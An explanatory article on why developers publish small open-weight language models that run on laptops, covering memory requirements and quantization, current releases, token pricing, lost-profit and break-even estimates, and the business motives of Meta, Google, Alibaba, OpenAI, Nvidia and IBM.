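# Why developers release small AI models for local use: the incentives of open-weight and closed providers

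## Small models that run on a user's own computer, and who publishes them

A small local model is an AI language model that fits in the memory of one consumer computer or phone. At the end of 2026, that means up to roughly 30 billion parameters on a good laptop. People download these models, usually for free, and can then use them without an account or internet connection. Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have published some, as have start-ups and non-profit institutes. Several of these companies also sell access to models over the internet, so each has to decide which models to sell, which to give away, and on what terms.

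### Weights, and what a download changes

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. IBM describes these numbers, the parameters, as "the numerical settings an AI model learns during training". A training program shows the model some text, and the model predicts the next token, a unit of text that is usually a piece of a word. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and saves the numbers, which are called the model's weights. A "30B" model has 30 billion of them. Anyone who has the file can run the model, because the software that turns weights into answers is short by comparison and free to download. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

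Most people never download the model file. The developer keeps it on its own servers, and other software sends requests there through an interface called an API. Under per-token pricing, the provider charges for the tokens that the model reads and writes, usually quoting a price per million. The start-up Thinking Machines charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for its model Inkling 2 Mini, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens going in and 2,000 coming out costs a quarter of a cent. Anyone can also download Inkling 2 Mini for free.

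An API provider can read the prompts, raise the price, swap the model for a newer one or close an account, but it can't do any of this to a copy running on a user's own laptop. This matters a good deal to some users. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, gives the example of a financial firm whose regulator may forbid sensitive data from leaving the premises. Users who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. Some API providers offer fine-tuning too, but they set the limits, and the adapted model stays on their hardware.

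A user who downloads a model takes over its security and upkeep, and a consumer machine handles only one or a few requests at a time. A deployer (a firm that builds an application on a model made by another developer) with thousands of simultaneous users will still want a data centre. It can rent one and run the free weights there, or buy tokens from another company that does. Publishing weights therefore exposes a developer to competition from other hosting companies as well as from users' own computers.

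People use "open" loosely for all of these models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows and whether or not the training data is public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation, so that others can reproduce it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set roughly the same requirements in its October 2024 definition of open-source AI, and O'Reilly finds that almost none of the headline models meet that definition. Olmicro, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one fully open family. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different points in training.

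With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. A closed on-device model runs on the user's device, but the device or software maker installs, updates and controls it. These models are usually built into a phone's operating system. Such a model may look just like an open-weight model when the phone is offline, but the phone's owner can't decide when it changes and has no file to fine-tune or move to another machine.

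### How 30 billion parameters fit on a laptop

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to get bytes. Developers commonly train and publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that size, 30 billion parameters take 60 GB, which is too much for nearly every laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory as the practical minimum for running Meta's 30B model Muse Glimmer at 16 bits. At 4 bits, 30 billion parameters take 15 GB, which fits on a laptop with 24 or 32 GB and leaves some room for everything else the machine is running.

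Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen steps on that scale. Rounding reduces quality somewhat, but developers can limit the loss by preparing the model for the low-bit format themselves instead of leaving users to compress it afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-20b, which *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes as natively quantized and able to run in 16 GB of memory. Thinking Machines trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a 4-bit format.

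Actual model files are larger than the parameter count and nominal bits per weight suggest. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it should need about 13 GB. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 GB, or an average of six bits per weight, partly because the last four layers use an 8-bit format. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and training models locally, recommends a smaller 17.6 GB version and offers others down to 9 GB, according to its *Inkling 2 Mini*. Ollama, the maker of another popular program for local models, is more cautious and recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory in its *inkling-2-mini*. Thinking Machines' researchers ran the model offline on a 48 GB MacBook Pro during a flight, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

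The model also needs working memory, and this is the part that "runs on a laptop" tends to leave out. While it works, a model keeps a record of every token in the conversation so far. The size of that record follows from the dimensions that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3.8-27B. Sixteen of its 64 layers keep a record that grows with the text. Each stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for four "heads" of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that makes:

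16 layers × 2 × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

A 32,000-token conversation therefore adds about 2 GB. The model's full window of 262,144 tokens would add about 17 GB, more than the 13.5 GB that the weights take at 4 bits. Someone who wants short answers can use a much cheaper computer than someone who wants the model to read a whole code base.

Designers have been trying to reduce this memory use. In Olmicro, only one layer in five keeps a record that grows with the input. Even the longest input the 2.7B version supports takes less memory than its weights, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release.

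Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For example, gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. This makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because all 21 billion parameters must still fit in memory.

Small models have also improved because of distillation, or training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger model Muse. The stronger model can also belong to another developer. Thinking Machines trained its first Inkling partly on data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A company that has already paid for a large model can make a good small one comparatively cheaply.

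### Current releases

The table lists seven small releases or model families as they stood in early December 2026. Two of them, Olmicro and Granite Docling V2 from IBM's Granite family, date from November 30. A Japanese AI news site gives Granite Docling V2's licence as Apache 2.0, in a listing alongside らぼまる's *Olmicro 2.7B、モデルや学習データを公開 同サイズに匹敵しトークン減* (2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on Alibaba's August releases, is the source for Qwen3.8-27B's licence.

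| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence | Memory needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | Ai2 | Nov 30, 2026 | five sizes, 275M to 2.7B | — | about 5.4 GB at 16 bits for the largest | Ai2 |
| Granite Docling V2 | IBM | Nov 30, 2026 | — | Apache 2.0 | — | らぼまる |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | Nov 20, 2026 | 26.4B (3.4B active) | Apache 2.0 | about 20 GB; a Mac with 32 GB or more | Thinking Machines, Ollama |
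| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Aug 10, 2026 | 30B | Apache 2.0 | about 15 GB at 4 bits | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Aug 2026 | 27B | Apache 2.0 | about 13.5 GB at 4 bits | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 | Google | by early Apr 2026 | 2B, 4B, 26B (4B active), 31B | — | about 15.5 GB at 4 bits for the largest | O'Reilly |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Aug 5, 2025 | 21B (3.6B active) | Apache 2.0 | 16 GB | OpenAI |

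Figures marked "at 4 bits" or "at 16 bits" come from the arithmetic above and exclude working memory. "Active" parameters are those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for one token. Where a cell holds a dash, readers can check the developer's model card before relying on the model. Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, is common in the table even though these developers earn money in very different ways.

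These models are surprisingly good at coding. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-27B solves 61.7% of SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software problems, against 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model since superseded. The comparison is loose because Alibaba ran its own model on a corrected set of tasks but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports a similar complaint that the release as a whole lacks a complete like-for-like comparison with rival open models.

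Small models do worse on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many fields, Alibaba reports scores of 30.8 for its Qwen3.8-27B and 40.0 for Opus 4.6. The likely reason, according to Thinking Machines, is that the number of facts a model can store depends mostly on its total number of parameters. Search tools make up part of the gap, but they require an internet connection.

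Independent testing by Artificial Analysis gave less favorable results. On its index, which combines many tests, Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, the same as Qwen3.8-27B, while OpenAI's paid GPT-6 Luna scores 28. A free model of this quality could replace some, but not all, of what people now pay for.

### What the publishers live on

The developers in the table all publish small models but have little else in common. They differ in where their money comes from, and the sources fall into roughly four groups.

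Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on selling tokens, and their customers might use a capable free model instead. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, and OpenAI has rarely published its own. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and it did not offer them through its own API at launch. OpenAI wrote at the time that open models "complement our hosted models". In economics, a complement is a product that people want more of when another product gets cheaper. Chips, for example, are a complement of free models. Showing that OpenAI's paid models are complements of its free ones in this sense would require evidence about customers, which the launch announcement does not include.

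Other publishers have businesses besides selling models. Meta makes its money from advertising, and it published Muse Glimmer four months after launching Muse Spark, a larger model with closed weights. Google has advertising, phones and a cloud service. Alibaba has online shops and a cloud service, and IBM sells software and consulting to large organisations. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and also publishes models, including Nemotron 3 Nano, which Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* mentions alongside IBM's Granite 4. A free model need not earn anything itself if it brings one of these companies more business elsewhere.

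Thinking Machines is an example of a third source of income, services around open models. According to Axios, the company is betting that businesses care less about having the smartest general-purpose model than about having one they can make their own. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that its model Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company presents Inkling as a good base for customisation, and it sells Tinker, a platform for customising models.

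The last group is funded by grants and public money. It includes Ai2, which says that researchers asked it for small models they could study on modest hardware. Its smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to train on a single eight-chip machine, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines, which is modest by the industry's standards. Universities and national projects also build small models, often for languages that commercial developers serve badly. O'Reilly mentions SEA-LION, from Singapore's AI research group, and Sunflower, which Sunbird AI built with Makerere University for 31 Ugandan languages. Sunflower's developers started from Alibaba's Qwen, so a project of this kind may depend on a commercial company continuing to publish its models.

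One firm can fall into two groups. Thinking Machines sells customisation, but it also sells tokens from Inkling 2 Mini, the same model it gives away. Alibaba has cloud and shopping businesses, but the download page for Qwen3.8-27B also advertises a coming hosted version with a longer default context and built-in tools. Google gives away Gemma and sells tokens from Gemini. A company's motives can therefore differ between models, and even from week to week. When Thinking Machines launched the 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026, it kept the weights closed and offered the model only through Tinker. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

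### The release decision

A developer that has trained a 30B model can sell access through an API and keep the weights, build the model into a device or application and keep control of it there, or publish the weights, with or without the data and code. Only publication is irreversible, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

A company that sells tokens first needs to know how many paying customers would switch to its free model, and how many of those it would have lost anyway to another developer's free model. If the release costs the company money, some other benefit has to make up for the loss, and the company needs to know whether that benefit is real or only hoped for. A non-profit has no token revenue to protect, but it does have funders and a mission that may or may not call for publishing everything.

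The developer then has to decide how large a model to release, under which licence, and how soon after the paid version. Someone has to judge whether strangers could do serious harm with the weights, including after fine-tuning away the developer's safeguards. The file also has to reach people who have never used a command line, usually through software the developer does not own. Once the model is running on a million private machines, it is unclear who, if anyone, still controls what it does.

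## Estimating what a free local model costs a company that sells tokens

When a customer moves work from a paid API to a free model on a laptop, the API's owner loses profit equal to the price of those tokens minus the cost of producing them. The loss depends heavily on which work moves. For example, OpenAI charges a hundred times as much per token for its large model, GPT-6 Astra, as for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

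### Price, serving cost and margin

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, usually about five times as much. A model can read the tokens of a prompt all at once, but it writes an answer one token at a time, which occupies the chips for longer. To compare models with a single number, take a request with 10,000 tokens going in and 2,000 coming out, and average the price over all 12,000. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for GPT-6 Luna, which gives:

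(10,000 × $0.10 + 2,000 × $0.50) ÷ 12,000 = $0.17 per million tokens

The table does the same for a large and a small model from each of three companies. The Anthropic prices come from the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Model Pricing*. For Google, Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives an introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon that was due to double on December 1, and the table uses the doubled price. The last row gives the hosted price of Google's Gemma 4 31B, a laptop-sized open-weight model, from the comparison site LM Market Cap.

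| Model | Read / written, per million tokens | Average at 5 read to 1 written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (large) | $10.00 / $50.00 | $16.67 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (large) | $8.00 / $40.00 | $13.33 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (large) | $4.00 / $20.00 | $6.67 | Morph |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | $1.00 / $5.00 | $1.67 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.17 | OpenAI |
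| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (small) | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.15 | Morph |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights, hosted) | $0.12 / $0.37 | $0.16 | LM Market Cap |

Many customers pay less than these list prices. OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate response, and a tenth of the usual input price for text the model has recently processed.

The serving cost of a token is the hourly cost of a server divided by the number of tokens it handles in an hour. For example, a hypothetical $20-an-hour server that handles 200 million tokens an hour costs 10 cents per million tokens. If the server is half idle, the cost doubles to 20 cents. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to generate a token. A busy server does this once for many customers' requests, while a laptop usually does it for one. A data centre can therefore produce tokens more cheaply than a laptop, even though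 it has to pay for staff and buildings.

Sellers rarely say what their tokens cost to serve, but Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives some idea. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.863 billion for the quarter, or 58% of revenue. That includes spending on more than answering customers, such as training new models, so the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) is probably above 42%, unless Anthropic has large direct costs besides compute.

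Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks low, since revenue that quarter was 2.08 times the company's entire compute bill, which leaves 52% of revenue after compute. The calculations below assume that half the price of a token is margin, though the true figure surely differs between models.

### The lost-profit estimate

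The basic estimate is one line:

lost profit = tokens now sold × share a local model could replace × (price − serving cost)

A hypothetical seller has two models, priced like Luna and Astra. Each month it sells 100 trillion tokens from the small model for $16.7 million and 10 trillion from the large one for $166.7 million. Half of this combined revenue is margin, so the seller makes $91.7 million a month before other costs.

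The seller now publishes a 30B model that could replace 30% of the small model's tokens and 3% of the large one's:

- Small model: 100 trillion × 30% × $0.083 per million = $2.5 million a month
- Large model: 10 trillion × 3% × $8.33 per million = $2.5 million a month

The two losses are equal, even though the customers who leave were buying a hundred times as many tokens from the small model as from the large one. A seller that counts only the losses from its cheap model, the obvious competitor of a free local one, will miss half the cost. The seller has most reason to worry about the simple work that some customers send to an expensive model out of habit.

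The estimate can also start from revenue instead of tokens. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges. The same share of third-quarter revenue would be about $13.4 billion. If local models replaced 5% of that at a 50% margin, Anthropic would lose $335 million in profit a quarter, a little over half the $567 million operating loss.

Subscriptions made up the other 21%, and the formula fits them poorly. Claude Pro costs $20 a month however little the subscriber uses it. A light user costs Anthropic very little to serve, so most of the $20 is lost profit if that person cancels. Light users with simple questions are also the subscribers a laptop model could most easily satisfy.

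The share in the formula is an upper limit, because many customers who could switch won't. It also has to account for the free models already available. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a capable 27B model, today, so the tokens a company still sells go to customers who keep buying despite that option. Another free model of the same quality would replace few of those sales. To replace more, a new release has to be better or easier to use than existing free models, or come from a company that customers trust more. For example, some firms that won't use a Chinese model might try an American one.

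### When a laptop is cheaper than the API

A customer who switches to save money compares the API bill with the cost of a computer and its electricity. The two are equal at this volume:

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of the computer ÷ (API price per token − electricity per token)

The cost of running a model locally depends on the machine. This example assumes a customer buys a $2,000 laptop only to run a model and keeps it for three years, which comes to $55.56 a month. The laptop processes 500 input tokens a second, generates 30 output tokens a second and draws 60 watts while working, and electricity costs $0.17 per kilowatt-hour. With five input tokens for each output token, a million tokens in total take about two hours and cost 2 cents in electricity.

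| API model replaced | Break-even tokens per month | Laptop's working time per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 380 million | 25 hours |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 million | 2.3 hours |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.4 million | 34 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.2 million | 17 minutes |

The laptop can never pay for itself against Luna, because it would have to run more than 24 hours a day. A $1,000 machine that is twice as fast would have to run about six hours every day to break even. Breaking even against Haiku takes around 2,800 requests a month of the size used here. A programmer running an automated coding tool could make that many, but someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would not. The low break-even figures for Argon and Fable apply only if a small model can do the work, and it can't do most of what people buy those models for.

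Many people already own a suitable laptop and would pay only for electricity. For them the local model is cheaper from the first token, but a Luna customer who uses 5 million tokens a month would save only 73 cents.

Luna also outscores Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini on Artificial Analysis' index. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to stop using the cheapest paid models. People who switch to a model on their laptop are more likely to want privacy, offline access, or a model that nobody else can change.

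Laptops are even less suitable for the customers who bring a seller the most revenue. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, and together they accounted for 74% of its revenue. At Haiku's price, $100,000 a year buys 60 billion tokens, which would take fourteen of the laptops above running day and night to process. A customer of this size that wanted a free model would usually run it on rented servers or buy tokens from a company that hosts it.

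### Servers in short supply, and servers already paid for

The formula assumes that a seller stops paying for the servers a lost customer was using. Whether that happens depends on how much capacity the seller has.

If other customers are waiting, the seller can give them the freed capacity and lose almost nothing. Anthropic was close to this position in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5.0 billion that quarter on servers rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. With fewer customers, it could have rented fewer of these servers, so the serving cost in the formula should be that of the most expensive servers in use, which makes the lost profit smaller. Anthropic was also growing so fast that 5% of its sales equaled about twelve days' growth.

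A seller with idle servers is in the opposite position, because it has already committed to paying for them and saves little besides some electricity when customers leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's compute commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows. Sacra counts about $895.4 billion in total commitments, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year.

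Consider again the 5% of Anthropic's usage revenue, which comes to $670 million a quarter:

| Anthropic's capacity | Serving cost saved, as a share of price | Lost profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers waiting to buy | nothing saved, but capacity resold | close to zero |
| Can drop costly short-term servers | 75% | $167 million |
| Can drop servers at average cost | 50% | $335 million |
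| Already committed to the servers, and can't refill them | close to none | close to $670 million |

The filing does not give a ratio, so the 75% figure is based on the assumption that short-term servers cost 50% more than average. A release that costs little during a shortage could become expensive a year later, and the developer can't take the weights back. A seller should therefore run the estimate with both this quarter's capacity and the capacity it expects to have over the model's useful life.

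### Rival hosts and the price of what remains

Published weights also let other companies sell the same model. They didn't pay to train it, so they can charge little more than the cost of running it. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally at less than 10% of what the frontier labs charge per token. He compares open weights to generic drugs. Because customers could switch, the original maker cuts its price towards the generic's and tries to stay ahead with something new, which also benefits customers who never switch.

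For the seller this can cost more than the customers it loses. When a customer leaves, the seller saves the serving cost, but when it cuts its price it still has to serve every token. The fuller estimate has a second term:

lost profit = profit on tokens that leave + (tokens still sold × price cut)

The imaginary seller lost $5 million a month to customers who left. If it also has to cut the large model's price by 5%, it loses another $8.1 million a month on the Astra-priced tokens it still sells, which is more than it lost from all the departures.

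Prices for small models have fallen. Axios reported in July (*OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026) that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI released Luna's successor in September at half the input price and less than half the output price. Axios names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and contractual discounts cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

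We can't attribute all of this to free weights, because closed sellers have also been undercutting each other. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, went on sale in July at $1.25 and $4.25. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Mark Zuckerberg complaining that other labs' pricing has "very high margins". Models also get cheaper to run as developers improve them, and sellers might have passed on some of those savings even without free weights.

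Some of the pressure on companies that sell tokens comes from firms that build on open weights. Sacra notes that the coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor can now do work in-house that it might otherwise have bought from Anthropic or OpenAI. Kimi K2.5 is far too big for a laptop, but a deployer could build on a 30B model in the same way.

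### How much work has moved

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes the most direct study of how often customers choose open models, which the economists Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech conducted. Nagle and Yue tracked daily token use from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software reach many companies' models through one API. They combined this data with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and user ratings from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

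On average, open models cost $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86, about eight times as much. The open models averaged 89.6% of the closed models' performance. They usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Yet closed models still accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70%, and get better benchmark scores, by switching to open models that outperformed the closed ones they were using. They applied this to an estimated $35 billion market for AI inference and estimated possible savings of about $25 billion a year. That figure is a rough and uncertain ceiling on the revenue token sellers could lose, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on inference and the estimate leaves out the cost of switching.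 Nagle says companies build whole systems around a closed model, and moving them takes work.

The more useful finding for a release decision is that OpenRouter's customers still bought four tokens from closed models for every one from an open model. The service is designed for changing models, so its customers are unusually willing to switch. A seller that uses the share its free model *could* replace in the formula will probably overstate the loss several times over. But the figures are more than a year old and cover open models of all sizes, including ones that need a data centre. A laptop model can store less knowledge, so it should take longer than 13 weeks to catch up, at least on work that depends on facts.

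*State of AI*, a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that small open-weight models (under 15 billion parameters) have a falling share of use in OpenRouter's data, while use of medium ones (15 to 70 billion) has surged. Mozilla.ai objects in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that people run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them. Small models are the most likely to be missing from the data because they are the cheapest to run at home.

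This is a fair objection, though Mozilla.ai gives no count of local use either, and it offers a product that tracks such use. OpenRouter's report also counts the 27B and 30B laptop models as medium, so some of the growth in that class may come from models that people could run at home but chose to pay a host to run. Cheap closed models also do well on OpenRouter. Sacra reports that in the week ending August 18, 2026, soon after its price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there by tokens processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

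Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because share prices of companies that sell closed models should fall when a good open model comes out if investors expect open models to hurt those companies. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He estimated how much bond yields moved beyond their usual trend on each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, then added up the daily movements. The method accounts for releases that fall close together.

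Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference is statistically strong, but the evidence for the rise alone is weaker. Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, for example because open models lead more firms to borrow and invest. Björkegren also says the release dates may have coincided with other news.

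His results for shares are more direct evidence about lost profit, but they are too noisy to support a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When all the releases are included, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open ones. None of these companies makes most of its money from selling tokens, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares to study. Once Anthropic's shares trade, someone could repeat the test on a company that mainly sells tokens.

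Björkegren also cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their relative price and ability. Open models therefore compete with closed ones, even if most customers don't switch.

### Why a token seller might publish anyway

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) gives several reasons for publishing the two gpt-oss models, some of which are stronger business arguments than others.

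The strongest argument that a free model costs OpenAI little concerns customers who can't buy its tokens at all. Some governments and institutions can't let data leave the country or use an outside cloud service. OpenAI loses nothing when they use gpt-oss, because their "tokens now sold" in the formula are zero. They may later buy other services from OpenAI or use its models for work with looser rules. The argument now also applies in part to customers who want to fine-tune. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so a published model would compete with very little of its business there.

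OpenAI also wants countries to build on what it calls "US-led rails" and presents open weights as an incentive for "swing states" to choose American AI. If a ministry would otherwise have downloaded Qwen, OpenAI loses no sale by offering gpt-oss, and the ministry gains some familiarity with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI also says in the post that the release fits the White House's AI Action Plan, which favours open-weight models. A company that wants government contracts and friendly regulation has an obvious interest in saying so, regardless of how the release affects token sales.

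OpenAI's other argument is that there is a network effect, because developers who use the same model write software and improvements that help its other users. This is plausible, and OpenAI points out that Linux spread this way. But a developer who has built everything around gpt-oss can keep running it for free or pay a rival host to run it. To know whether such developers go on to buy GPT-6 tokens, OpenAI would have to compare their later spending with that of similar developers who never used gpt-oss, and the post contains no such figures.

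OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight successor to gpt-oss. The releases on its website from July 9 to November 4, 2026 include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and several smaller paid models, but no such successor. Over the same months, OpenAI cut Luna's price to about what hosts charge for Gemma 4 31B. At that price, Luna can serve many of the customers who might have wanted a free model, though not those who need to keep their data on the premises, and OpenAI keeps the revenue and control of the weights.

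On cost alone, OpenAI could now publish another 20B or 30B model fairly safely, because Luna already sells at open-model prices and, at a 50% margin, earns only about 8 cents per million tokens. The remaining danger is that customers may find the free model good enough for work they now send to the larger models, Sol and Astra.

Anthropic, which has never released the weights of a Claude model, has more to lose from releasing a small one. Even FlashProve, open-source code it released in November 2026, is meant to prove which model produced an answer without revealing the weights, according to Sacra. Anthropic also has safety objections to publishing weights, but its prices alone give it a reason not to. Haiku 4.5 costs ten times as much as Luna and, at the same 50% margin, would earn about 83 cents per million tokens. If Anthropic published Haiku's weights, and if the model costs about as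 much to run as Gemma 4 31B, other hosts could offer it for around a tenth of Anthropic's price.

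## Finding what pays for a model that a company gives away

A company that gives away a model has to pay for it with money from somewhere else. The usual source is a complement, such as chips or servers, that more people will buy if the model is free. A rough test of whether this works is:

gain = extra sales of the complement × the company's share of them × profit per sale − cost of the model − profit lost on the company's own tokens

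A hypothetical graphics card maker sells no tokens, earns $1,000 in profit on each card and has 80% of the market. It spends $30 million on a 30B model and publishes it for free, and 100,000 people who would not otherwise have bought a card buy one to run it. The company sells 80,000 of those cards and makes $80 million in card profit. If it charged $100 for the model and the price deterred half of those people, it would collect $5 million for the model but lose $40 million in card profit.

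A rival with 10% of the market gets a different answer:

| | Company with 80% of card sales | Company with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the model is free | $80 million | $10 million |
| Profit if the model costs $100 | $45 million | $10 million |
| Cost of making the model | $30 million | $30 million |
| Gain from giving it away | $50 million | −$20 million |

The smaller company would do best to let the larger one publish, since it would then earn its $10 million without training anything.

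The hardest number to find is how many extra graphics card sales the model caused. The company knows how many cards it sold, but it has to guess how many buyers would have bought one anyway, to play games or to run a free model that already existed.

### What the publishers sell

Nvidia is the closest real company to the large card maker. The analyst firm RedMonk writes in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that Nvidia "simply wants to sell as much hardware as possible" and that its margins can cover the cost of its Nemotron models. Nvidia gives a more public-spirited reason in its open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The letter also asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, for which Nvidia would sell many of the chips.

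Nvidia's conduct fits RedMonk's explanation. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, Nvidia published a guide to running it on Nvidia hardware and advertised a speed of 20,000 tokens a second on a single chip. In November 2026 it did something similar for GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model. Nvidia's *DGX Station* page shows that model running across two of its desktop machines. Nvidia can earn money from a good open model whoever trained it, so it could leave the training to others. It may train its own Nemotron models as insurance, because other developers can stop releasing theirs at any time.

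Better free models don't always help chip makers, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model in December 2024, and about a month later Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. A model that runs on a laptop could also move spending from data-centre chips to consumer ones, including those Apple makes for MacBooks.

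Cloud companies benefit less directly from small models, because someone who runs a model on a laptop doesn't pay for servers. They hope developers will try the model at home, build something popular with it and then rent servers from them for their users, though developers could rent from a competitor instead. RedMonk thinks Alibaba and Google have developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring business to their clouds.

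Alibaba's licences suggest that it considered how much rival clouds could earn by hosting its models. It published the 27B version of Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The large model needs a data centre, so rival clouds could earn much more from hosting it than from hosting the small one. Alibaba may have had other reasons for licensing them differently.

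Google has several complements, since it sells advertising, cloud services and its own AI chips, and it controls Android. On Android phones it supplies Gemini Nano, a closed on-device model. On laptops, where Apple and Microsoft control the operating system, it offers Gemma's weights to anyone. Google may be giving weights away where it couldn't control the model anyway, although the smallest Gemma models also fit on phones. It also has a reason to favour closed models, because it sells access to Gemini and has invested in Anthropic.

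Many of IBM's software and consulting clients want to run a model on their own premises. RedMonk says IBM designs its Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, for specific business tasks. It adds that relying on Granite ties a client more closely to IBM than relying on another company's model would. IBM can charge for what a free download lacks. In *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), an article on Muse Glimmer, Futurum analyst Nick Patience writes that the Apache 2.0 license comes without indemnity, support, a schedule of safety updates or anyone to call when an agent goes wrong.

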